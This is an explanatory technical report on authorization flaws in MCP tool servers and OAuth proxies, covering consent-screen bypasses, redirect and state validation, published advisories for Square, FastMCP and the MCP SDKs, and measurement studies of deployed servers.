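The proxy must keep a list of approved clients for each user and check it before every upstream login. If it records approvals in a cookie, the cookie must identify the client. If the cookie recorded only that Maria had consented, her approval of client-A would also admit client-B.

The consent screen must name the client, list the upstream scopes and show the redirect address. The address is the most useful of these against an impostor because clients that register dynamically choose their own names, so client-B can use the name of Maria's real application. Obsidian found proxies whose prompts left out such details, and users may approve such a prompt without knowing which client is requesting access.

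The proxy must also compare the redirect address in each login request with the registered one, as an exact string and without wildcards. Otherwise an attacker could combine an approved client's identifier with their own address. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025) reports that a Cloudflare library for adding OAuth to servers had this flaw until version 0.0.5. The library checked the address when a client exchanged a code but not at the start of the login, where the check matters much more. The flaw was exploitable in the many applications that automatically re-approved clients a user had approved before. In a note on the advisory, the library's author said he had known about the requirement but forgot to put the check in the code.

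Two further protections make sure that an approval is the user's own decision. A hostile web page could load the consent screen in an invisible frame, positioned so that Maria presses "approve" when she means to press something else. The proxy must tell browsers not to display the screen inside another page. A hostile page could also make her browser submit the approval form without any click. The proxy can prevent this by putting a secret value in the form, which the hostile page can't read, and rejecting submissions that lack it.

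### Tying the approval to a browser

An attacker can get around all of these protections by approving the screen personally. Obsidian describes the method:

1. The attacker starts a login for client-B in the attacker's own browser and approves it on the proxy's consent screen.
2. The proxy redirects that browser to the upstream authorization server. The attacker copies the address and doesn't follow it.
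3. The attacker sends the copied address to Maria. Her click takes her straight to the upstream server, so she never sees the proxy's screen.
4. The upstream server remembers her approval of mcp-proxy and sends her browser to the proxy with an upstream code. The proxy finds that someone has approved client-B and sends its own code to attacker.example.

The proxy has checked that someone approved client-B, but not that the approval came from the browser that finished the login. It can check this with `state`, a value that it includes in its upstream request and that the upstream server returns unchanged with the code. The proxy must generate a random state for each login and tie it to the approving browser, for example with a cookie. When a browser returns from upstream, the proxy compares the returned state with the one stored for that browser. In the attack, the attacker's browser has the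 matching cookie and Maria's doesn't, so the proxy rejects the login. Each state must work only once and expire quickly, for example after ten minutes.

The proxy must set the state cookie after the user approves and immediately before it redirects the browser upstream. If it set the cookie when the consent screen loaded, the cookie would show only that the browser had opened the screen. The attacker could send Maria's browser to the consent screen for client-B, and it would keep the cookie even if she closed or ignored the page. The attacker could then send her browser directly to the upstream server with the same state. The upstream server would skip its own consent screen, the returned state would match the cookie, and the proxy would issue a code for client-B without Maria's approval.

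This attack works only if the attacker knows the OAuth state value. A properly random value is hard to learn, but some proxies build it from the client's identifier and redirect address, which the attacker chose. The Model Context Protocol guidance forbids setting the state cookie before the user consents, even if the state is random.

Even a cookie set at the right moment can fail if an attacker can plant one. The proxy hasn't identified Maria when she approves a client, so the cookie identifies only a browser. Browsers normally let a site such as shop.example.com set cookies for all of example.com. An attacker who controls any subdomain can put their own approval cookie in a victim's browser, then send the victim to the copied upstream address. The cookie and the state match because both come from the attacker's login. Obsidian demonstrated this problem on the tool server of Wix, a website-building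 company.

Obsidian's researchers assumed that a Wix subdomain was vulnerable and simulated the takeover on their own machine, so they showed that the cookie was weak but not that an outsider could have reached it. The fix is to begin the cookie's name with `__Host-`. Browsers accept a cookie with that prefix only from the exact host that will receive it, so a subdomain can't plant one.

### Flaws in Square's server and in FastMCP

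In July and August 2025, Obsidian reported flaws that allowed one-click account takeovers in tool servers at several well-known organizations, and the vendors fixed them in late September. Square, a payment company, had a server that let agents query merchant data and process transactions. The server had a consent screen but was still vulnerable to the copied-address attack. Anyone who had previously authorized the server was at risk. One click by the victim gave the attacker all the permissions the victim had granted, including access to transaction history and bank account details.

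After an earlier report of the flaw, Square restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register. Existing clients kept their old addresses, so an attacker who had registered a client before the change could still carry out the attack. Obsidian nevertheless recommends such restrictions as an extra defence. For example, a proxy might accept only addresses on the user's own machine, addresses that open a particular desktop application, and domains the operator has approved. The Square case suggests that new restrictions should also apply to existing clients. MCP's maintainers added explicit guidance on these attacks to the security documentation on 25 November 2025.

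FastMCP, the framework for building tool servers, has had three published flaws of this kind in its OAuth proxy:

| Published | Affected versions | Flaw | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Before 2.13.0 | A new client could use the user's earlier upstream approval without any prompt | 2.13.0 |
| 31 March 2026 | Before 3.2.0 | The proxy didn't check that the returning browser had approved the client | 3.2.0 |
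| 19 May 2026 | 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 | The proxy could silently reuse remembered approvals when another site sent the browser | 3.3.0 |

The October advisory describes the basic attack with Entra ID as the upstream authorization server. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) rates its severity at 8 out of 10. The flaw published in March allowed the copied-address attack. The advisory in NCSC-NL's record confirms the flaw only for logins through GitHub, but a review of the source code indicated that it affected every integration whose provider can skip its consent screen.

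Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026) describes the flaw published in May. In configurations that remembered approvals, another website could send a user's browser to the proxy's authorization page, and the proxy would approve the login without asking the user. Version 3.3.0 shows the consent screen if a browser header indicates that the request came from another site, or if that header is missing. The first affected version, 3.2.0, also fixed the March flaw.

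Neither Obsidian nor the FastMCP advisories report an attack on real users. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) notes that the March flaw is not in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and puts the probability of exploitation below 1%. This is only modest reassurance, because in the upstream service's logs the attack would look like an ordinary login by the account's owner through a client the owner has approved.

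### Client ID metadata documents

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated dynamic client registration. According to the protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers may remove it in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, or keep it longer.

*Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes the problems with dynamic client registration. An authorization server has to accept whatever name and logo a new client submits, so a fake application can produce the same consent screen as the real one. The server also has to store every registration without knowing which ones are still in use. If it deletes a registration, the client has no reliable way to find out before its next login fails. Many clients avoid this by registering again at every login, which adds more records.

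The replacement is the client ID metadata document, a small file that the client's developer publishes on the web. The file's address serves as the client's identifier. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets out how a login uses it:

1. The client sends the file's address, say app.example/client.json, as its identifier.
2. The authorization server downloads the file, which must contain that same address, the client's name and its permitted redirect addresses.
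3. The server checks that the redirect address in the login request is on the list. If it is, the server asks the user for consent.

A client should use a pre-registered identifier if it has one, and otherwise a metadata document. If the authorization server doesn't support metadata documents, the client falls back to dynamic registration.

An attacker can no longer claim to be Maria's application while sending the code to attacker.example, because only someone who controls app.example can add a redirect address to the file. The authorization server can also base decisions on the domain. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), the current draft of the standard, suggests showing an extra warning to the first 100 users of a client, or when the client's domain was registered only recently. A company's administrator can approve an identifier before any employee uses the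 application. This is nearly impossible with dynamic registration, because the identifier doesn't exist until the application registers.

Metadata documents alone still don't stop the attack on a proxy. An attacker can publish a valid document at attacker.example and list a redirect address on the same domain. A proxy without its own consent screen would let that client in just as it let in client-B. The July 2026 rule on proxy consent mentions only dynamically registered clients, but the reason for it applies equally to clients with metadata documents.

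Impersonation also remains possible. In Parecki's example, an attacker registers acme-login.com to pose as acme.com and publishes a convincing document there. He concedes that a server with no domain policy, which accepts every document, is about as exposed to impersonation as it was under dynamic registration. If a developer lets a domain expire, the next owner can also take over the client's identity.

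### Impersonation through localhost

Desktop applications usually receive the authorization code at localhost, a name by which a computer refers to itself. Every program on the machine can use localhost, so the address doesn't identify a particular application. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, the proposal that brought these documents into MCP, describe an attack that takes advantage of this:

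1. A malicious program on Maria's computer starts a login and gives the identifier of her real application.
2. The authorization server downloads the genuine document and finds a localhost address on its list.
3. Maria sees the correct name on the consent screen and approves.
4. Her browser delivers the code to localhost, where the malicious program is listening.

The attacker's program started the login, so it has the PKCE verifier and can redeem the authorization code. In the proposal's version of the attack, the program listens on the same port as the real application. It does not always need the same port, because the draft standard exempts port numbers in localhost redirect URIs from exact matching.

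This attack is harder than one that begins with a link, because the attacker first needs a program running on the victim's machine. Dynamic registration carries the same risk as metadata documents. MCP requires authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning when a client uses only localhost. But Maria's real application would trigger the same warning, so the warning wouldn't help her spot the impostor.

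Phone platforms can confirm that a login comes from a genuine copy of an application, but Parecki says desktop platforms currently can't. Carleton and Parecki suggest that the developer run a service that signs a short-lived statement for each genuine copy. This would make the attack harder, but an attacker could still relay requests to that service.

If upstream services accepted metadata documents, agent clients could log in there under their own identifiers instead of the proxy's static one, and the services could run tool servers that need no proxy. Obsidian expects more services to do this. But when it tested 78 MCP authorization servers after the November 2025 revision, only three supported metadata documents. The standard was still a draft in November 2026.

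## How well do deployed tool servers protect the login process?

Researchers found the flaws in Square's server and FastMCP by examining one product at a time, which gives little idea of how common such flaws are. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026), led from Fudan University, tested the logins of 119 tool servers and found at least one flaw in every one. But some of the flaws do harm only in combination with others, and the servers are not a random sample.

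### From 28,715 candidates to 119 servers

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines reachable over the internet, for text typical of MCP servers. After removing entries that repeated an address and port, they had 28,715 candidates. A script sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one that was not a tool server.

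Of the 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29.00%) used a static token or API key.

A server that only searches public documentation may not need a login, so the 40.55% is not a count of flaws. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or office addresses. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the sample, so we can't use this case to estimate how often open servers expose private data.

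For the login tests, the team needed servers with which a client could register automatically. This requirement and several practical obstacles removed most of the OAuth servers:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| Metadata listed no registration address | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
| Required no login after all | 32 | 699 |
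| Could not be tested | 573 | 126 |
| Completed the login without any user action | 7 | 119 |

Of the 573 untestable servers, 316 had strict company access controls, 207 failed to connect or run, and 50 returned a "not found" error when the client tried to register.

These removals also raise doubts about the wider figures. More than a third of the 1,118 servers were duplicates, such as several addresses for one deployment, and the researchers removed them only at this stage. The 40.55% is therefore a share of network addresses, and the share of separate deployments could be higher or lower. The 32 servers that required no login show that the classification also had errors. Servers behind firewalls may be missing because the search engines can't reach them.

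The Fudan study found dynamic client registration at 46% of OAuth servers, but Obsidian Security found it at only 4%. The two teams probably counted different things. Obsidian explains its figure in terms of the login systems of existing online services, while the Fudan team looked at tool servers, which often add registration because the upstream service lacks it.

### Nine types of flaw

The researchers connected to the servers with Microsoft's Copilot in Visual Studio Code and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and altering web requests. Their own plug-in grouped the messages into complete logins and separated the login to the tool server from any second login upstream. It detected some flaws from the traffic alone and tested for others by sending altered requests, for example with the PKCE challenge removed. The researchers inspected consent screens by eye.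 They also checked all 379 alerts by hand and rejected 54 as false. Most of these arose because the plug-in stopped after five redirects and missed checks that the server made later.

| Flaw | What the server does wrong | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Open redirect registration | Lets an anonymous client register any redirect address | 114 |
| PKCE downgrade | Accepts a login with no challenge, or with one that is not hashed | 81 |
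| Consent page bypass | Doesn't show the user the redirect address | 72 |
| Open redirect | Accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Blind client trust | Accepts a client identifier that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | Requires PKCE from its clients but omits it in the upstream login | 12 |
| Nested context pollution | Trusts a redirect address that an attacker can alter inside the state value | 7 |
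| Code replay | Lets a client redeem the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Weak state | Uses a state value that is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though not enough to change its overall findings. Its counts for the nine flaws add up to 335, but it gives the total as 325. It reports PKCE downgrade on 68.1% of servers in the results but 67.5% in the recommendations. The lower figure matches 81 out of 120 servers, so it may be left over from an earlier sample. The paper also calls PKCE downgrade the most common flaw in its recommendations, although open redirect registration affected 33 more servers.

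Eighteen servers had a flaw in the connection between the two logins, layer inconsistency or nested context pollution, and one server had both. Layer inconsistency is often the milder of the two, because a thief who has only the upstream code can't redeem it if the tool server identifies itself upstream with its own secret.

### Altering a redirect address inside the state value

Of the 119 servers, 81 send the user to a second login at an upstream service. When the user comes back, the tool server has to identify which client is waiting for the result. Forty of the 81 write that information, including the client's redirect address, into the state value they send upstream. The state comes back with the user, so the tool server doesn't have to store anything.

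The state passes through the user's browser, however, and anyone who starts a login can read it. Seven servers failed to check whether someone had changed the address inside. One was a server for managing databases, whose name the researchers withhold. An attack on a user such as Maria would go like this:

1. The attacker starts a login at the tool server and copies the link that leads to the upstream authorization server.
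2. The attacker decodes the state value in the link, replaces the redirect address with attacker.example, and encodes it again.
3. Maria clicks the altered link and logs in at the genuine upstream service. That service checks only the tool server's own redirect address, which is correct.
4. Her browser returns to the tool server with a valid code and the altered state.
5. The tool server reads attacker.example from the state and sends the authorization code there.

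Obsidian's unnamed server, described in the previous section, had the same flaw, so two teams have found it independently.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that the tool server keep the redirect address in its own storage and send only a random state value upstream. A tool server could also sign the state to detect any change. But neither measure stops the copied-address attack that worked on Square's server, so the tool server must still tie each approval to a browser.

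### An open redirect combined with missing PKCE

In another of the study's cases, a server through which agents edit documents and projects accepted redirect addresses that the client had never registered and didn't require PKCE. The attacker takes an ordinary login link, changes the redirect address to attacker.example and deletes the PKCE challenge. When the victim approves the login, the server sends the authorization code to the attacker, who can redeem it without a verifier because the server recorded no challenge. The flaw's identifier is CVE-2025-69898.

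The open redirect alone seems to be enough, although the researchers present the attack as requiring both flaws. An attacker who writes the login link can replace the challenge with their own instead of deleting it, and will then have the matching verifier, as in the attack on OAuth proxies. An exact comparison of redirect addresses, which the Model Context Protocol rules already require, would have stopped this attack, but compulsory PKCE would not have.

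PKCE is meant to protect logins that an honest client starts. Under the rules, MCP clients must send a hashed challenge whenever they can, and must refuse to log in if the authorization server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE. The Fudan test showed that 81 servers accept a login with no challenge or a weak one, but not that they ignore a proper challenge. PKCE may therefore still have protected many honest users of those servers against stolen codes.

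Optional PKCE does make a different attack possible, in which the attacker obtains a code for their own account and inserts it into Maria's login. If the server issued that code without a challenge and then ignores the verifier that Maria's client sends, her agent connects to the attacker's account and may save her documents there.

### How dangerous is open registration?

The study found that 114 servers (95.8%) let anyone register any redirect address. Seven of the nine vulnerability identifiers the researchers obtained are for this flaw. However, dynamic registration exists to admit clients the server has never seen, and a web-based agent application needs a redirect address on its own domain. MCP requires only that a redirect address use HTTPS or point to the user's own machine.

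Registering attacker.example doesn't help the attacker until a victim's login sends an authorization code there. The victim has to click a link, and the consent step has to fail. This step can fail because it is missing, because the attacker bypasses it, as at Square, or because the victim approves a screen that doesn't show where the code will go. In the researchers' example, which uses a server that gives coding agents access to error reports, the victim approves the consent screen.

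A server can also accept any redirect address at registration and block the attack later. *La vulnerabilidad OAuth en MCP que roba cuentas con un click* (Blanco, 2026) describes such a scheme, which the company Stream Vessel published in November 2026. Each user keeps a list of up to ten permitted redirect addresses, and the server checks the list after the user logs in. The Fudan test would still record a flaw in this scheme, because it checks only whether registration succeeds.

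The published counts allow a better estimate. Only five of the 119 servers restricted redirect addresses at registration, and 72 didn't show the address at consent, so at least 67 had both flaws. On those servers, an attacker could register a client under a familiar name, and the user would have no address to check it against. That is a serious weakness in more than half the sample, although the attacker still has to persuade someone to click and, where there is a consent screen, to approve.

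The most direct failures are less common. Fifteen servers (12.6%) would send a code to a domain completely different from the registered one, and seven accepted an altered address inside the state. The other 13 servers in the open redirect count accepted smaller deviations, such as an unregistered path or an IP address written as a single decimal number.

These figures may not apply to other tool servers. The researchers chose the 119 servers because those servers supported dynamic registration, so 95.8% can't be the rate for OAuth tool servers in general. Judging by their metadata, 1,310 of the 2,428 servers don't offer dynamic registration, so at most about 46% could have this flaw. The 316 servers behind company access controls may have had more careful operators than the 119 that a stranger could test. For the other flaws, the sample could overstate or understate the general rate.

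Flaws are also common among ordinary OAuth providers. In *OAuch* (2022), which Zhou and colleagues cite, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen examined 100 providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE. The rate among tool servers was higher, at 68%, but the two studies chose their samples differently.

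For ethical reasons, the Fudan team used only its own accounts. Where a full attack would have required a real victim, the researchers stopped once they had confirmed the flaw and tried the remaining steps in a controlled setting. The study is good evidence that many public tool servers omit checks that MCP requires, but it doesn't measure how many accounts an attacker could have taken over.

### A client that sends its credentials to an attacker

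A client can also give credentials away, even if the authorization server makes no mistake. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the maintainers of MCP's official Python library disclosed such a flaw in September 2026. The flaw arose from how a client finds out where to log in. The client asks the tool server for the address of its authorization server, then downloads the authorization server's metadata, a document that lists the addresses for each step of the login.

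Suppose that Maria's application already has credentials for login.example, including a client secret, which is a password for the application itself. She connects it to a hostile tool server:

1. The tool server refuses the first request and names evil.example as its authorization server.
2. The application downloads the metadata from evil.example. The document lists the genuine login page at login.example, but the address for exchanging codes is at evil.example.
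3. The application opens Maria's browser at the genuine login page. She approves, and the code returns to her application.
4. The application sends the code, the PKCE verifier and its client secret to evil.example.
5. The attacker presents all three to login.example and receives a token.

PKCE fails here because the client hands over the verifier. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the whole exchange in a test and obtained a token with every permission granted to the application. The attacker can keep using the client secret until someone changes it.

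The flaw is worse for programs that log in as themselves, with no user present. Such a program sends its credentials straight to the token address, so connecting to a hostile server is enough to expose them. The maintainers rated the severity 7.5 out of 10 for these programs and 6.5 where a person has to start the login.

The weakness was public about six months before the fix. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* includes a working demonstration in which a client reads the false metadata with the library's own functions and then sends its credentials to the attacker's server. Belt had reported the problem to Anthropic, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate. MCP's maintainers already had an open proposal to make clients check who issued a login response.

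### How checking the issuer helps

This is a form of mix-up attack, the threat that MCP's new check on login responses is meant to counter. The defence relies on the issuer, the web address that identifies an authorization server. One check is not enough, because the attacker can give false information in different places.

The hostile metadata might list login.example as its issuer even though it came from evil.example. The client can detect this by comparing the issuer in the document with the address it used to look up the document. The OAuth metadata standard, RFC 8414, already required this check, but Belt found that the Python library skipped it.

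The attacker can pass that check by giving evil.example as the issuer while still listing the login page at login.example. The new check on the login response catches this. Under the July 2026 rules of the Model Context Protocol, the client records the expected issuer, here evil.example, before it opens the browser. When Maria approves, login.example adds its own name to the response that carries the code. The client compares the two names as exact strings and, because they differ, stops before it sends the code anywhere.

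This defense works only if login.example includes its name in the response, which the rules recommend but don't yet require. A client must reject a response without a name if the metadata indicates that one will be included. But in this attack, the attacker writes the metadata and can leave that indication out. If login.example doesn't send its name either, the client accepts the response and the attack succeeds. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later revision.

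In *OAuth 2.1*, a discussion on the mailing list of OAuth's standards group, Luo supports making this defence compulsory for MCP. Luo's research found practical mix-up attacks on platforms that connect online services to one another and on "token vaults", which store credentials for AI agents. In another OAuth defence, the client uses a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected this for MCP because a client's metadata document is a fixed file and can't list an address for every authorization server the client might use.

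Belt also proposed requiring every address in the metadata to be on the same host as the issuer. That would stop the attack even when login.example omits its name, but it would also reject honest providers that spread their login over several hosts, as Google does.

A program that logs in as itself never receives a login response, so it has no name to check and must know in advance which authorization server its credentials belong to. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, says the July 2026 revision reinforces the principle that client credentials stay tied to the authorization server that issued them.

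The Python library applies this principle only if the developer supplies the name. Versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 are vulnerable, and versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix. For the two supported components that log in without a user, the maintainers' advisory warns that "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Version 1.30.0 produces a warning, but Python hides that kind of warning by default. The Hacker News explains that developers should also delete stored client registrations once, because the older ones aren't tied to an authorization server. Developers also need to change a client's secret and revoke its tokens if the client may have connected to an untrusted server.

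### Keys that follow a redirect

A client can check the issuer correctly and still expose its credentials if the server it contacts redirects the request. The maintainers of the TypeScript library disclosed such a flaw, CVE-2026-111769, alongside its missing audience check. When a server redirected a client to another domain, the library sent the client's custom headers and the session identifier to the new address. KIberblick's example of such a header is `X-API-Key`, which often carries a static API key.

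Redirects with status codes 307 and 308 tell a client to repeat its full request at the new address, and in those cases the library also sent the request's contents. During an OAuth login or renewal, these could include the refresh token and the client secret. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* reports a similar flaw in the Python library. It also followed redirects to any host and forwarded custom headers and, for the same two status codes, the request's contents.

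A hostile tool server gains little by redirecting a client's key, because it has already received the key. The danger is greater when an honest server redirects the key to an address someone else controls, perhaps because its operator let an old domain expire or an attacker can influence the redirect. This may be why the maintainers rated the TypeScript flaw as medium severity.

The flaw affects the original TypeScript package up to version 1.31.0 and the newer client package from 2.0.0 to 2.2.0. Developers can fix this flaw, unlike the audience flaw, without changing their own code. From versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0, the client follows redirects only within the same origin (the same scheme, host and port). Keys that have already leaked remain exposed after the update, so developers who can't rule out a past redirect to an outside host should replace their keys.

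## Should a shared server act with its own account or with each user's?

A tool server can check every login correctly and still show users data they have no right to see. This risk depends largely on which credential the server attaches to its upstream calls. A service account belongs to the server and has the same permissions whoever is asking. A delegated credential lets the server act for one named user within that user's permissions.

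### One request under two designs

Suppose a company connects its payroll service to a tool server that all employees share. Tom runs payroll and may read every salary, while Maria may read only her own. Maria asks her agent for all salaries, and the agent calls the tool server.

If the server uses a service account, that account must be able to read every salary to serve Tom's requests. When Maria makes a request, the payroll service receives it from an account with full access and returns the whole list, because it can't identify her as the requester. Only the tool server can stop her, which requires its own correct, up-to-date copy of the payroll service's rules.

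If the server uses a delegated credential, the payroll service can identify Maria as the user behind the request. It applies its existing rules and returns either her own salary or an error.

The access conditions in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* make the difference exact. The paper writes permissions as a set R of pairs, where (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource and

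(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

Here the tool server takes the agent's place in the second pair. With a service account, the payroll service checks only (server, salaries), which is in R no matter which user made the request. With a delegated credential, it checks (Maria, salaries), which is not in R, so the request fails. A server that holds only Maria's credential for this call can't use its own permissions by mistake.

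| | Service account | Delegated credential |
|---|---|---|
| Tom asks for all salaries | He gets them | He gets them |
| Maria asks, and the server checks her rights | The server refuses | The payroll service refuses |
| Maria asks, and the server has no such check | She gets all salaries | The payroll service refuses |
| Name in the payroll service's log | The server | Maria, and sometimes the server too |

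The third row matters most in practice, because developers do leave checks out.

### Servers that used one token for every caller

In 2026 the security company Pluto Security described two popular tool servers that would use their own credentials for anyone who could reach them. The first, described in *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access*, was a community-built server for the code host GitLab, with more than 200,000 downloads. It held a personal access token, which a GitLab user creates so that a program can act in that user's name. Depending on the user's rights, such a token could let a program read and change private code and expose the secrets that a company's build system uses.

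The server's standard container setup accepted network requests without a login. Anyone who could connect could call more than a hundred tools with the owner's token, and one of those tools could reveal the token. A second flaw let callers make the server send a token to any address they chose, if its operator had turned on a setting for companies that run their own copy of GitLab.

Pluto reported the first flaw on 8 March 2026, and version 2.1.27 fixed both on 22 June. The server now will not start in the exposed mode without a password unless the operator overrides this. But everyone shares the same password, and two employees with different GitLab permissions still both get the token owner's access through the server.

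The other was the official server from CircleCI, a company that runs automated software builds and tests. It had more than 142,000 downloads a month. Its documentation described two ways to run it for a team. In the recommended setup, each developer's client sent that developer's own token. In the other, labelled "interim", the server held a single token and clients needed no credential. With that token, callers could start builds, roll back releases and read build logs.

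The code behind this used the caller's token if the request contained one, and the server's own token if it didn't. According to Pluto Security, operators who followed the documentation for the interim mode therefore ran an open endpoint without misconfiguring anything. One tool let callers run their own commands inside the company's build system. Even a server on a developer's computer was at risk, because a hostile web page the developer opened could send it requests.

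CircleCI fixed the command flaw in version 0.16.1 and changed the default so that the server requires a caller's token unless the operator turns this off. Version 0.17.0 blocks requests from unknown web pages. Neither of Pluto's reports describes an attack on a real company.

Both cases began with a missing login, which would be a mistake under either design, but the shared token made the consequences much worse. The dangerous part was the fallback, which used a stronger credential when a request arrived without one. In CircleCI's recommended mode, a stranger who sends no token gets nothing, because the server has no token of its own to use.

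In CircleCI's recommended mode, each client sends its own CircleCI token to the tool server, which passes it on to CircleCI. This keeps each developer's access separate, but it is essentially the token passthrough that MCP's rules forbid.

### Caller identity confusion

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, looked for similar faults in the source code of 6,137 tool servers. They use the term "caller identity confusion" for cases where one user authorizes a server and it reuses that authorization for later calls without checking who makes them. One of their examples, a server for the messaging service Slack, logs in once at startup with a powerful token, and anyone who can call its tools can read and post messages.

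The researchers built a program that traces each tool's code from the incoming call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, and checks for an authorization step between them. If the code contained such a step but its effect was unclear, the program ran the server to test whether the call succeeded. In a sample of 100 projects that the team examined by hand, the program found more than 90% of the authorization logic.

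It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure, but that figure combines several faults:

| What the server does | Servers |
|---|---|
| Makes no authorization check | 1,279 |
| Checks once, stores the result and reuses it | 242 |
| Checks while running, but relies on state in memory or applies the check inconsistently | 1,639 |

These counts add up to more than 2,846, apparently because some servers have more than one fault. The paper lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 of the 6,137 in neither group. Among the servers with a result, the insecure share is closer to 53%. Popular projects did no better, with only 23 secure among the 66 that had more than 1,000 GitHub stars.

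The counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most tool servers have persistent authorization. Only 242 servers show the plain form of reuse, checking once and never again. Even if every server in the last row also reuses one caller's authorization for another, the total is at most 1,881, about a third of the servers with a result.

The study also does not measure how many of these servers a second caller could reach. It connected both local and remote servers to the same test proxy. A local server that talks only to the application that started it normally has a single caller, so reusing that caller's authorization does no harm. Reusing it becomes dangerous when someone puts the same code on a network for a whole team, as with the GitLab server. The 46.4% is better read as the proportion of servers that would be unsafe to share than as the proportion that attackers can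 exploit today.

Huang and colleagues attribute the habit to how language models are deployed. In an ordinary web application, the program the user logs in to passes the user's identity along with each request. A language model often runs at another company and keeps no state, so a tool server can't rely on it to identify the user. Developers therefore have the user authorize the server directly and store the authorization. This explains why they store it, but not why they don't record which user it belongs to. Under MCP's authorization rules, every HTTP request carries an access token, and the server can read the user's identity from that token without involving the model.

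The same applies to any other data that a server keeps between calls, such as a half-finished order. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that keeps such data now issues its own reference to it, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, an analysis by Descope, which sells login software, points out that such a reference looks like a business record and so tends to escape security review. According to the specification, servers should store the data under both the reference and the user's identity, which they take from the verified token. Someone who guesses Tom's reference then finds nothing, because the server looks for it under the guesser's own identity.

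### A response that reaches the wrong client

Delegated credentials protect data only until the upstream service responds. In October 2026, the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript library disclosed five flaws, including CVE-2026-111770, which could send that response to the wrong person. They rated it high severity.

MCP labels each request with a number and puts the same number on the response. The library's clients all count upwards from 0, so two clients routinely use the same numbers. This is harmless as long as the server keeps their connections apart. As KIberblick explains, the trouble started when a developer created one server object, or one transport (the part that sends and receives messages), at startup and used it for everybody:

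1. Tom's client asks for all salaries in its request number 3.
2. Maria's client asks for the holiday calendar, also as request number 3.
3. The tool server calls the payroll service with Tom's credential, and the payroll service correctly returns the full list.
4. The library looks up where to send response number 3, finds Maria's connection, and delivers the salaries to her.

Every permission check in this sequence is correct. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* covers such cases with a separate condition, data isolation, which allows information to pass from its source to a recipient only if R contains that pair. The payroll service can't enforce this condition because it has no information about Maria's connection.

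The flaw affects servers that run versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the library's newer server package and serve more than one client over HTTP. Many developers probably copied the shared-object pattern from the official documentation, where the examples for four companion packages used it. Version 2.3.0 doesn't allow the objects to be shared, so an affected server stops working properly after the update until its developer changes the code to create new ones for each request or session. That code change also fixes the flaw on the older versions.

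The maintainers had seen this problem before. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), published on 4 February, records the same kind of leak in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the original package. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, traces that leak to colliding message numbers as well. The leak also affected software built on the library. According to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026), simultaneous clients of a package called mcp-handler could share tool results and even authentication context. There, the server could confuse users before making the upstream call and might then pick the wrong user's credential for it.

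### A separate upstream login for each user

The most widely available way to get delegated credentials is for each user to log in a second time, at the upstream service. The server stores the resulting token under that user's identity and uses it only for that user's calls. This works with any upstream service that supports OAuth, even one that doesn't support MCP.

The server can delay the login until the user calls a tool that needs it. If Maria calls a tool for which the server has no token, the server can reply with a request for her input and a link to the upstream login page. Her client shows her the link, she logs in, and the client repeats the original call. Under the July 2026 rules, a server may ask for input only while it is processing a request from that client, so a prompt should always follow from something the user started.

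The server must check that the same person starts and finishes the login. Suppose an attacker with an account on the same tool server starts an upstream login and sends the link to Maria. If she completes it and the server doesn't check, it stores her upstream token under the attacker's name, and the attacker's agent can then use her account. To prevent this, the server again uses a random state value, this time tied to the verified user.

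Earlier versions of the protocol supplied an identifier for each such prompt, and some developers used it as the OAuth state value, a shortcut shown in the documentation of two official libraries. The July revision removed the identifier. Descope notes that servers must now create and check their own state value instead.

### Token exchange

Separate logins become tedious when a company runs many services behind one authorization server. That server has already authenticated Maria and issued her a token for the tool server. Token exchange lets the tool server trade that token for one that works upstream, without prompting her. *RFC 8693* defines the request and the fields that describe who is acting for whom.

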